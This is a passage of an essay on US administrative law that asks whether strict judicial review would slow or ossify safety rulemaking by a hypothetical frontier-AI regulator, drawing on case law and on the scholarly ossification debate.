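# Whether intensive judicial review would ossify AI safety regulation

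## How courts review regulators and what makes review intensive

Judicial review of regulation is a court's examination of whether a regulator's decision is lawful and adequately reasoned. In the United States, most binding decisions by federal agencies can be challenged in court, and lawyers have disagreed for decades about how closely judges should examine them. Some argue that close review "ossifies" regulation by leading officials to make rules slowly, seldom revise them, or avoid making them at all. Skeptics find little evidence of this in how agencies have actually made rules. Others value close review because it restrains officials who would use regulatory power for unlawful ends, such as punishing their critics. The dispute now matters for AI because Congress is considering bills that would create a regulator for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

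Suppose such a regulator requires developers, before they release a model, to run a new safety test of how well it can break into computer networks without human help. A developer sues, arguing that scores on the test do not predict harm in the real world, that the regulator ignored a cheaper test, and that the statute gives the regulator no power over models before release. A court reviewing lightly would uphold the requirement if the regulator had some sensible basis for it. A court reviewing intensively would examine the evidence for the test, look for objections that the regulator failed to answer, and decide for itself what the statute means, so it could strike down a requirement that would survive light review. It might also suspend the requirement while the case is pending.

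### Rules, orders and guidance

The regulator could impose its test through a general rule, a targeted order or guidance. A general rule binds everyone in a class, such as every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold). A targeted order applies to one named firm or model, such as a refusal to approve a release. Guidance states the agency's views or policy without formally binding anyone. The Congressional Research Service, in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2016), similarly distinguishes between rules that bind the public, guidance documents that tell firms about enforcement priorities, and enforcement actions against particular people or companies.

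The form an agency chooses affects how much procedure it must follow before acting. Binding rules usually have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, while policy statements and interpretive rules are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of rulemaking. Form also affects whether anyone can sue. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP 2025), a rule is final when the agency has finished deciding and the decision creates rights or obligations. A developer that wants to challenge guidance will often have trouble showing that it creates obligations.

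Notice-and-comment rulemaking comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the statute that governs most federal agencies. The law professor Thomas McGarity set out the original steps in *Justice Denied* (2013), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The agency publishes a notice that names its legal authority and gives either the proposed rule's terms or a description of the subjects it will cover. It then lets anyone submit data, views or arguments. After considering these, it issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

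The federal courts of appeals have since added a good deal to this outline, and Richard Pierce (2026) lists the main additions in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*. The notice must adequately foreshadow the final rule and include the data the agency relies on, and the statement accompanying the final rule must respond to all well-supported criticism. In the example, the regulator would have to publish the experiments behind its test and explain why it preferred its own test if a commenter made a serious case for the cheaper one. Agencies under White House supervision must also send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before the rules become final, as the Congressional Research Service notes. An agency must generally repeat the whole procedure to amend or repeal a rule, so a regulator that finds a better test a year later has to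 start again with a new proposal.

Once the rule is final, the developer can challenge it in court. The judges generally consider only the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision, so a study published a month later cannot make up for a lack of support in that record. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can ask whether the agency had statutory authority, whether it acted reasonably and explained itself adequately, and whether it followed the required procedure.

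### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

The Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious" but does not define the phrase. For a long time, the test required very little of agencies. Pierce points to *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935), the Supreme Court's most recent account of the test when Congress passed the Act. The agency in that case made no findings, gave no explanation and offered no evidence, but the Court upheld its action because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible theoretical justification.

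The modern test dates from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Court rejected a decision to drop a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars. Under *State Farm* an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts it found to the choice it made. The Court named four faults that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

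- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A regulator that set its safety test so as to favour domestic developers would commit this fault if the statute spoke only of safety.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, for example that developers could train models to do badly on the test.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
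- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

Lawyers call the demanding application of this test "hard look" review, in which courts check the agency's evidence, its treatment of alternatives and its reasoning in detail. The four faults don't determine how strict a judge must be. Almost any problem has some aspect that the agency treated briefly, and a judge can call that aspect important or disregard it. The intensity of review therefore depends on several things that courts can adjust separately: how they treat facts and predictions, how complete a set of reasons they expect, who decides what the statute means, when a challenger may sue, how easily it can obtain a stay, and what happens to a faulty decision.

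### Facts and predictions

The Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) eighteen days before *State Farm*, and the case remains a leading authority for light review of scientific judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its power plant licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, because nothing would leak from the repository. The Commission admitted that this "zero release" assumption was uncertain, since water might enter the repository and carry radioactive material out. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the assumption because the uncertainty was real and the Commission had kept it from influencing any individual licensing decision.

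The Supreme Court reversed without dissent for three reasons. First, the Commission had adopted the assumption for a limited purpose. Second, the assumption was one figure in a larger table that overestimated other releases, including those before the repository closed. Third, in the passage that later lawyers quote, the Court said the Commission was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions, rather than simple findings of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential".

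A regulator's forecast of what next year's models will be able to do looks like a prediction of this kind, so under the reasoning of *Baltimore Gas* a court should hesitate to substitute its own. But the Court's deference was conditional. It stressed that the Commission had described how the repository might fail and discussed why those failures mattered little for a single license. An AI regulator that presented its test as a proven measure of danger and did not disclose its own staff's doubts would have a weaker claim to deference.

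The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025 (described in Bendisz 2026, *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its environmental impact statement ran to about 3,600 pages with appendices, but did not fully analyse the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The D.C. Circuit found the omission unlawful and cancelled the approval. The Supreme Court reversed, told lower courts to give "substantial" deference to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of these statements, and criticised them for intrusive review that had slowed or stopped construction projects.

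It is uncertain how far this deference extends beyond environmental statements. The National Environmental Policy Act, under which the case arose, requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to give them any particular weight, and the Court tied its deference to that purely procedural character. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), an analysis by Columbia Law School's climate law centre, therefore reads the decision narrowly and argues that the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test should apply if a gap in the study also means that the agency neglected a factor its governing statute makes relevant. The majority also thought the case "not close", so it did little to define the limits of deference. A statute on frontier AI would probably impose substantive safety duties, which would put it closer to *State Farm* than to *Seven County*. However, both the old authority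 and the new one favour light review of scientific predictions.

Light review does not necessarily mean more safety. In both cases the agency wanted to let something go ahead, and an environmental group lost the first case while a county with environmental allies lost the second. A court that defers to an AI regulator's technical judgment would defer when the regulator clears a model for release as well as when it holds one back.

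### Reasons and unanswered comments

Judges can scrutinize an agency's explanation closely without second-guessing its science, as in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). To reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state borders, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to reject the plans of 23 states and replace them with a single federal plan. It chose the required pollution controls by calculating the point beyond which more spending across those states would bring very little further improvement in downwind air. Commenters warned that some states might drop out, because the rejections of their plans were open to legal challenge, and that the calculation might come out differently for a different group of states.

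The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained, but it did not explain why the same controls would still make sense for fewer states. Courts then suspended one rejection after another, until the plan no longer applied to 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions it was meant to address. Five justices suspended the plan for the challengers, holding that they would probably win because the EPA had offered no reasoned response to the objection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, said the majority relied on an "underdeveloped theory" (quoted in The Driller, a trade magazine).

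A gap in the EPA's explanation was enough for the majority, which did not find that the agency's figures were wrong or that its controls would fail with fewer states. An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose it designed its safety test on the assumption that all the leading developers would run it, and a commenter asked what would happen if half of them fell outside the rule. The regulator would have to do more than reply that the rule would apply to the rest.

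American review is strict on this setting, but its legal basis is less secure than its long use suggests. Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2008, as an appeals court judge, that the duty to disclose technical data in advance has no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. Pierce thinks the same reasoning would allow the Supreme Court, where Kavanaugh now sits, to overrule *State Farm*. He hopes it will not, and recent cases suggest it will not. In 2025 the Court unanimously relied on the related duty to explain a change of position. There is a larger gap in review when the President acts directly. The Act does not apply to him because the Court does not count him as an agency, and Pierce doubts that he owes courts a reasoned explanation when he acts under one of the many statutes that give him power. A targeted order against an AI developer might face hard look review if an agency issued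 it, but not if the President issued it himself.

### Who decides what the statute means

The developer's third complaint was that the regulator has no power over models before release. Suppose the statute authorises "appropriate safety evaluations" of frontier models but does not specify their timing. Until 2024 a court would have applied *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* that year in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now use their independent judgment to find the single best reading.

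A court that interprets a statute independently may still conclude that the statute leaves a choice to the agency. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) describes how judges have applied *Loper Bright*. If an earlier case settled the meaning of a term under *Chevron*, that meaning stands. If the term is clear, the court applies it. If it is ambiguous, the court works out the best reading, and may give the agency's view "respect" in proportion to how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. The best reading may be that Congress left the choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using an elastic phrase such as "appropriate and necessary". The court then checks only that the agency stayed within the outer limits of its authority and acted reasonably. The word "appropriate" in the imagined AI statute could therefore greatly affect how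 intensively courts review the agency.

Goodwin and Holm, who write for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong regulation, collected 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57 percent, against 70 percent or more in studies of the *Chevron* period. The results differ sharply with the route the court took:

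| How the court resolved the question of meaning | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent had settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The term was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had left discretion to the agency | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

These figures count readings of statutes, and courts still rejected a few of the rules for other reasons after the agency had won on the law. The rows are also not independent of the outcomes, because a judge who has already decided that an agency went too far can call the statute unambiguous. The 4 wins in 19 therefore do not show that clear statutes are bad for agencies. Most of the disputed readings must also date from before the decision, when agencies could still count on *Chevron*. Agencies may do better in later years because they have learned to be cautious, even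 if judges behave the same way.

Observers disagree about whether agencies' win rates have fallen. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), accepts that they have and welcomes the drop as the correction *Loper Bright* was meant to bring. Justice Department lawyers, who defend the agencies, see less change. One told a tax law panel that agency win rates were "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters. Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reported the department's view that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

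The longest data series gives reason to doubt that doctrine makes much difference. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models, trained and checked against human experts' work, to classify about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals since 1875. He found no consistent link between how deferential the official doctrine was and how often agencies won. *Chevron* in particular had almost no visible effect. Stiglitz suggests that busy courts lack the capacity to work through most cases from scratch, so they tend to defer whatever the formal standard. In the few cases judges care about, he suggests, any doctrine is loose enough to let them reach the result they want. He also warns that win rates can hide an effect. If agencies adopt bolder readings of statutes under a lenient doctrine, they may win no more often than before, even though the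 doctrine has changed what they do.

Still, courts have struck down individual rules because of the change. In *Restaurant Law Center*, a trial court upheld a Labor Department rule under *Chevron*, but the appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and struck it down (OCWR, 2025). American review of legal interpretation is now strict in principle, but counts differ on whether it is somewhat stricter in practice than before or about the same.

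### Timing, stays and remedies

The remaining settings concern how long a rule can be challenged and what a challenge can do to it, more than how a judge reads it. They matter just as much to a developer deciding whether to comply and to a regulator deciding whether a rule is worth writing.

A developer can sue as soon as a rule is final, and *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) gave some challengers more time to do so. Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and in 2021 challenged a Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees issued in 2011. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the appeals court held that the suit came too late because the six-year limit had run out a year before the business existed. The Supreme Court held that the six years start only when the rule injures the plaintiff. For suits that attack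 a rule as a whole, most appeals courts had previously counted the six years from when the agency issued the rule. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded that new companies can now bring such suits against regulations that are decades old. New AI companies appear all the time, and under the default limit, one founded in 2035 could challenge a 2027 testing rule unless Congress wrote a shorter deadline into the statute.

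A stay suspends a decision while the case goes on. Courts weigh four factors, which the Supreme Court listed in *Ohio*: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. A strict court readily grants a stay on a plausible claim, while a lenient one lets the rule operate until the challenger has won, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Ohio* when it refused the stay that the Supreme Court later granted. Because there was serious harm on both sides, the justices based their decision on whether the challengers were likely to win. *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, by the law firm Sidley, adds that compliance costs a firm cannot recover count as irreparable harm. Almost every developer that has to run an expensive test could claim such costs,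 so a stay would often depend on a judge's early guess about the merits.

By the summer of 2025, according to a legal update in the Yale Journal on Regulation (2025), federal trial courts had issued 197 preliminary injunctions against the second Trump administration. A preliminary injunction forbids officials to act while a case runs, and has much the same effect as a stay. The administration had won 20 of the 25 emergency cases that the Supreme Court had decided. These disputes range well beyond safety rules, but they suggest that challengers can easily get quick relief from a trial judge and often lose it if the government goes to the Supreme Court.

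If the challenger wins, the court can remand the decision, sending it back to the agency for more work, and can also vacate it, cancelling it in the meantime. For a safety rule, vacatur can mean a year or more without protection. Vacatur is just as disruptive to a decision that permits something. The Board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025, according to the opinion in Rieders Travis's *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. The ruling calls for more restraint. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary, a court should not vacate an approval because of a deficient environmental statement unless there is reason to believe that the agency could not fix the deficiency. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* says that this could be read as a point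 about harmless error, a mistake too minor to change the outcome, or as an implicit endorsement of remand without vacatur, a practice on which the Court had never ruled. The ruling is only an early sign and concerns a procedural statute, but it points towards a milder remedy.

### Strict on law, lenient on science

"Strong judicial review" can therefore mean different things, and its supporters and critics often have only one of them in mind. The present Supreme Court wants judges to be strict about what a statute means and lenient about fact and policy. Bendisz treats *Loper Bright* and *Seven County* as the two main cases behind this approach. Bolinder (2026) also defends it, arguing that a court must first decide for itself whether the agency has the authority it claims. Only then should the court apply *State Farm*, under which it should not interfere with a rational and explained choice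 even if the choice seems unwise. *Ohio* does not fit this approach well, because the Court was strict about the explanation of a technical policy.

The approach depends on a clear line between law and everything else, and Bendisz reports an objection from the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule that no such line will hold. The Court announced a similar division in 1932. Within about a dozen years it had to decide whether newsboys were "employees" under a labour statute, and it deferred to the labour board even though it said that judges should interpret statutes. The word had a legal meaning, but applying it required knowing how newsboys worked and what the statute was for. An AI statute would raise the same difficulty. If it covered models that pose a "severe risk to public safety", a judge could treat the meaning of "severe" as law and decide it alone, or treat the danger of a particular model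 as a technical prediction and leave it to the regulator. The developer would argue for the first and the regulator for the second, and much of the case would depend on which description the judge accepted.

Outcomes may also depend heavily on who the judges are. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* analyses appeals from the same labour board. The board won 62 percent of its cases before panels of all Republican appointees, a rate nearly 30 percent lower than before panels of all Democratic appointees. That difference is about as large as the largest effect Goodwin and Holm attribute to the end of *Chevron*, and a regulator drafting a rule cannot know which panel it will face.

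## The argument that court review ossifies rulemaking

Critics of close review worry more about how agencies behave when they expect a lawsuit than about the rules courts strike down. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, appears to have been the first to call the result "ossification", in remarks at a Duke University symposium in November 1990, as Seidenfeld notes in *Demystifying Deossification* (1997). Pierce had already argued in *Two Problems in Administrative Law* (1988) that an important rule could take an agency close to a decade, and that some agencies were giving up on rules as a result.

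McGarity (1992) developed Elliott's remark into a thesis in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews now burdened rulemaking that its advantage over making policy case by case was no longer obvious, and that agencies had begun to look for ways to avoid it. In *Seven Ways to Deossify Agency Rulemaking* (1995), Pierce doubted that judicial review brought any significant benefit, so he welcomed every change in doctrine that would loosen it. McGarity was more guarded and acknowledged that review had benefits.

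Both men later narrowed the claim. Pierce did so in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), his reply to a statistical test by Yackee and Yackee (2012), *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. He admitted that he had often described ossification too broadly, and he limited it to controversial rules with high stakes, roughly the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant. McGarity went further in his 2013 Senate testimony, conceding that the process works reasonably well even for many rules with a major economic impact. He kept his claim for rules with especially high stakes, including those that launch a new regulatory program.

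An AI regulator's first safety rules would almost certainly count as "high stakes". But the narrower thesis is harder to test. If "high stakes" partly means that firms will spend heavily to fight a rule, the category already selects for slow rules, and finding slow rules in it is weak evidence that courts caused the delay.

### What ossification is supposed to do

"Ossification" covers three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The simplest is that court review makes rules take longer to write. How quickly an agency writes rules does not determine whether it keeps them up to date.

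McGarity also argues that agencies leave existing rules alone, because after the expense and turmoil of writing a rule they have every incentive not to reopen it. The law requires the EPA to re-examine its national air quality standards every five years, but the agency has rarely completed a review without a lawsuit forcing it to. He adds that agencies become less willing to experiment, because a trial rule that turns out badly will be expensive to undo. If he is right, the imagined AI regulator would keep a safety test that its own staff considered obsolete.

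The most serious claim is that agencies stop making rules. McGarity's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which in its early years set limits on workplace exposure to asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene, cotton dust and other hazards. Its output fell in the 1980s and 1990s. After 2001, he told the Senate, it issued no significant health standard. It did not propose a silica dust standard until 2013, though it expected the standard to save nearly 700 lives a year. Agencies can also make policy without rules, through individual enforcement actions or guidance. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, rarely uses its rulemaking power unless Congress orders it to. It sets policy through enforcement actions instead, so firms may learn the standard only when the agency applies it to one of them.

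McGarity's account of OSHA leaves out the agency's 2006 limit on hexavalent chromium, which it issued after a federal appeals court ordered it to stop delaying. As with the air quality standards, a court made an agency move faster. The ossification thesis concerns only suits that challenge agency action, but judicial review also includes suits that compel it.

### Delay that courts do not cause

Rules can be delayed for reasons that have little to do with judges. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to write detailed analyses of the costs and benefits of major rules. According to McGarity, one such analysis can cost more than a million dollars and take a year or more of staff time. Although McGarity is a leading author of the thesis that court review ossifies rulemaking, he thinks agencies' wish to avoid review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory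 Affairs may do more than anything else to drive them away from rulemaking.

Congress has added requirements of its own, such as separate analyses of a rule's effects on small businesses and on state budgets. It has also given agencies more work than they have staff to do. Seidenfeld reports that by April 1988 the EPA had met only 15 of 66 deadlines in the main hazardous waste statute. Some officials also don't want to regulate, perhaps because industry has captured the agency or because the President favours deregulation, which he can often achieve by letting rules stall. The gap in OSHA's standards began when George W. Bush took office and lasted through Barack Obama's first term, which suggests that politics was a cause but not the only one.

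One way to separate the delay caused by courts from other delay is to ask how much would remain if judges deferred more and nothing else changed. The White House would still require a cost-benefit analysis, and the agency would still be short of staff. But the causes are not fully separable. Although no one can sue over a poor cost-benefit analysis as such, challengers can use it to attack the rule as arbitrary, so the agency has reason to make the analysis more thorough than the White House requires. Seidenfeld describes the same effect with environmental impact statements, which give courts material for questioning the decision itself.

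Official and academic accounts divide the blame differently. In 1993, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, called for reconsidering the burdens that both statutes and judicial review had placed on rulemaking. The law review article *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* blames courts, with help from Congress and presidents, for making rulemaking relentlessly more burdensome, and attributes most of the courts' contribution to the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

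### The causal chain and its weak points

The argument against the courts has four steps:

1. Courts demand a full record and a reasoned answer to every substantial comment.
2. An agency cannot predict which gap in its record or reasoning a court will consider serious.
3. Losing is expensive, so the agency prepares for every objection it can imagine.
4. Staff and money are limited, so the agency writes fewer rules, leaves old ones in place, or makes policy by other means.

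Courts have come to demand much more than the "concise general" statement that the Administrative Procedure Act requires. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit warned agencies not to take those words literally, and the statement for a major rule now fills hundreds of pages, according to Pierce. The best objection to the ossification argument is that courts vary a great deal in how strictly they review rules. In the mid-1980s, by Pierce's own figures, the D.C. Circuit upheld fewer than 30 percent of the agency actions it reviewed, while the other circuits upheld 74 percent. The Supreme Court can also be very lenient about scientific predictions, as it was in *Baltimore Gas*. However, if challengers can choose the court, the agency has to write for the strictest one.

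Seidenfeld explains that agencies find courts hard to predict partly because judges may not appreciate the technical problem. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA expected pollution controls to keep improving, but federal trial judges did not share its optimism and hesitated to hold local firms to standards that might prove impossible to meet. The agency could either compromise with the polluters or pay for demonstration projects to prove the standards feasible. Agencies also cannot tell which side issues a court will treat as central. Pierce wrote in 1995 that any competent lawyer with enough resources can find something that an agency arguably failed to discuss properly.

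An agency also cannot know how much analysis will satisfy a court. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court was not satisfied with the car safety agency's evidence that motorists would disconnect automatic seatbelts. But the available data came from people who had chosen to buy such belts or from cars with manual ones. The agency could not study a representative group of cars with automatic belts because none existed. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if a court wanted evidence about models that no one had yet trained.

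Much of this uncertainty arises because the test is vague and judges differ. Pierce examined 34 decisions in which D.C. Circuit judges on the same panel disagreed about whether an agency had acted lawfully. In 26 of them, the disagreement was between Democratic and Republican appointees. The same judges could disagree just as much about a more lenient test, so this uncertainty would remain. An agency might even find it easier to satisfy a strict test with exact requirements than a lenient but vague one.

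The claim that agencies over-prepare rests on observations of how they work. McGarity has seen an agency invite public comment on its own staff's summary of earlier comments, to check that the staff had understood them. Agencies have also added economists, health scientists and panels of outside experts to their internal reviews, partly to reassure courts. Seidenfeld says these reviews greatly delay rules and tend to weaken them, because only a proposal acceptable to many kinds of expert gets through.

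Some of this work is valuable, however. Jordan argues in *Ossification Revisited* that judicial scrutiny can improve rules by making agencies reason carefully and answer to the public, and that its drawbacks may be smaller than critics say. Officials often have to spend money to learn what a rule will do, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to spend it. To show that agencies prepare too much, a critic has to show that the extra work was worth less than it cost. The length of the documents doesn't establish whether it was, but a round of comments on a summary of comments is plausibly wasteful.

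A prediction based on the argument's last step, that more burdensome rulemaking leads to fewer rules, has failed. In 1991, Pierce predicted that the courts would deter the federal energy regulator from using rules to restructure the electricity industry, and that shortages would result. Rossi (1994) questioned whether judicial review explained the regulator's preference for deciding case by case, and suggested that this approach might work. In 1996, the regulator opened the transmission grid to competing generators through a general rule, though fear of the courts may have delayed it.

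### Seidenfeld and McGarity on softer review

As a remedy, McGarity proposed that judges review rules the way a professor grades a pass-fail paper on a topic he knows only a little about. The professor may think the analysis poor and disagree with the conclusion, but he fails the paper only for an inexcusable gap, an obvious misquotation or signs of dishonesty.

Seidenfeld agreed that rulemaking had become needlessly cumbersome, but thought this remedy could do more harm than good. Judges would get no concrete guidance from a new metaphor, so a judge who wanted a particular result could still reach it. Agencies would also keep piling up data, because non-expert judges would still need the record to check whether the agency's reasoning made sense. And if review became so weak that agencies no longer feared it, they might stop thinking hard about their decisions. His example was a health department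 rule that restricted abortion counselling at federally funded family planning clinics, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Seidenfeld argued that because *Chevron* required courts to accept any reasonable reading of the statute, the department never bothered to analyse the policy effects of its reading. He preferred specific changes in how courts carry out close review.

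McGarity (1997) replied in the same volume of the Texas Law Review, in *The Courts and the Ossification of Rulemaking*, that judicial scrutiny had ossified rulemaking. By 2013 he and Seidenfeld disagreed less. McGarity still recommended the pass-fail approach, but he told the Senate that softer review would leave more room for arbitrary decisions. He also found it hard to imagine statutory wording that would require less intensive review than "arbitrary and capricious" already does. This supports Seidenfeld's point that relabelling the test would change little. It shows that Congress would have trouble writing a remedy, but courts may still delay rulemaking.

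Seidenfeld later reassessed the whole critique in *Why Agencies Act* (2009). The four-step argument leaves out the subject of his title, which is what motivates agencies to act. Making a rule harder to issue prevents it only if officials do not want it enough to do the extra work. A statutory deadline, a disaster or pressure from the President can be reason enough to do years of extra work. McGarity testified, for example, that the EPA issued many rules in the years before 2013 because its statutes generally required them and its officials were determined. He added that the effort used up resources the agency was unlikely to have again.

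If that is right, close review should most hinder rules that no one has ordered an agency to write. An AI regulator with a statutory duty to adopt a safety test would probably adopt one eventually, but it could more easily put off replacing the test two years later if no deadline required it.

### From car safety rules to recalls

Supporters of the thesis rely heavily on case histories. A well-documented case can show that a ruling derailed a rule and what officials did next, but not what the agency would have done under lighter review. Case histories also can't establish how often rulings derail rules, because scholars tend to study rules that went wrong.

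The best-known history is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), in which Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst followed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress told the agency in 1966 to write safety rules for cars. Its most important rule required passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect occupants who take no action. The agency set limits on the force and deceleration that a crash-test dummy could register, and let manufacturers choose the devices to meet them.

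In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that the passive-restraint requirement was reasonable but sent the rule back because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummies exactly enough to guarantee that identical tests would give identical results. Few people had treated this as a serious issue before the ruling, and some manufacturers had said they could comply. By Pierce's count, the agency took seven years to produce a policy that would survive review. Meanwhile, political support for ambitious safety rules faded.

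NHTSA turned to recalls, in which it could order a manufacturer to repair a defect in a particular model. Courts were more tolerant of decisions about specific cases than of general rules. But a recall deals with a defect in cars already on the road, while a rule can make every new car safer. Seidenfeld notes that the agency's chief counsel told a senator that judicial review was preventing NHTSA from issuing certain rules. This is unusually direct evidence that courts changed what an agency did, although a lawyer for an agency producing few rules has an obvious motive to blame the courts.

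Court review is not the only possible explanation. Manufacturers fought the rule, the Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the statute, not the court, set the requirement for "objective" criteria that the dummies failed. Courts also later protected passive restraints, when *State Farm* stopped the agency from simply dropping the requirement. The Chrysler case does show how a minor technical question can hold up a whole program. An AI model can give different answers to the same test on different runs, so a developer could object to a safety test much as Chrysler objected to the dummies.

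### The asbestos ban

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, as Judge Jerry Smith recounted in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies and held public meetings. In 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk and proposed several ways to restrict it. Over the next two years it updated its data, took comments and allowed cross-examination. The final rule, issued in 1989, banned most asbestos products in three stages. The agency estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million. According to Nakayama (1992), this was the first time the agency had used the Toxic Substances Control Act to impose a comprehensive ban across several industries.

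The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the ban down in 1991. For some products, the EPA had calculated the benefits from exposure estimates it disclosed only after the hearings closed, so critics could not respond. The court also faulted the agency for failing to give proper weight to less burdensome alternatives and for refusing cross-examination of some witnesses, though it would not have overturned the rule for that refusal alone.

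Only a ban on new uses of asbestos survived (EPA, *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*). Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency never again tried to use its power under the Act to prohibit a chemical, and that people long regarded the law as a dead letter. Congress rewrote it in 2016, and the EPA issued a new asbestos rule in 2024. That rule went to the Fifth Circuit too, where the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2025), one of the challengers, filed its reply brief in September 2025.

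The ten years of preparation are weaker evidence for the thesis than they look. Congress had required cross-examination and replaced the arbitrary-and-capricious test with a stricter one, requiring "substantial evidence" in the record. The judges were therefore applying a demanding law, even if they read it severely. The EPA's response to the ruling is stronger evidence. The court had sent the rule back for reconsideration, so the agency could have disclosed its estimates, compared the alternatives and tried again. American use of asbestos was already falling steeply, which gave the EPA less reason to repeat the work for that material but does not explain why it gave up on banning other chemicals. Losing a single case after a decade of work seems to have discouraged it from using the power at all.

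### Steamboat boilers

Pierce cites the Steamboat Safety Act of 1852 as an example of regulation without court review. Exploding boilers were then a notorious cause of death, with 273 people reported killed between 1825 and 1830. The Act created a Board of Supervising Inspectors that could make rules about boilers and license the people who ran them. Congress required the board to give reasons for its actions but imposed no other procedure, and federal courts had no power to review those actions. Pierce reports that within five years the board had taken all the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. He contrasts this with NHTSA, which took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard.

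*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw 2008), the historical study that Pierce relies on, gives other reasons for the success. It shows that Congress wrote many of the technical requirements into the Act itself. They covered the thickness and quality of boiler iron, the size of water pipes, safety valves, and a pressure test at one and a half times the normal operating limit. Experts had long agreed on much of this, and a Senate committee had recommended many of the provisions twelve years earlier. The board therefore started with settled science and a detailed statute, and a regulator of frontier AI could not count on either. Because Congress introduced the technical requirements and the new system of regulation together, we can't tell from the 80 percent fall how much the board's freedom from review contributed.

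An earlier steamboat law makes the comparison even less favourable. Under an act of 1838, owners asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, who collected five dollars for certifying the boilers. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants, and captains could go to whichever district had the most lenient inspector. The act also required crews to open the safety valves whenever a boat stopped, although an official report in 1848 warned that opening them by hand could cause an explosion. Congress took fourteen years to replace this system, even though no lawsuit was delaying it.

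## What studies of rulemaking speed have found

To find out how common cases like the asbestos ban are, some researchers have counted and timed large numbers of rules. Most of them measure the time between an agency's published proposal and its final rule, because the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, records both dates. By this measure, most federal rules take less than two years, far less than the decade Pierce described. He has replied that the researchers timed the wrong rules and missed the longest part of the work.

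### Interior Department rules, 1950 to 1990

Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis by comparing Interior Department rules from before and after courts adopted hard look review. The department's four main rule-writing agencies (for Indian affairs, public land, wildlife and national parks) existed throughout the period, while the EPA and OSHA date only from around 1970 and so have no earlier record to compare. The Yackees gathered every proposal on which the department invited public comment and matched each to any final rule that followed, which gave them 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. They divided these at the end of 1975 because McGarity had dated ossification from the second half of the 1970s.

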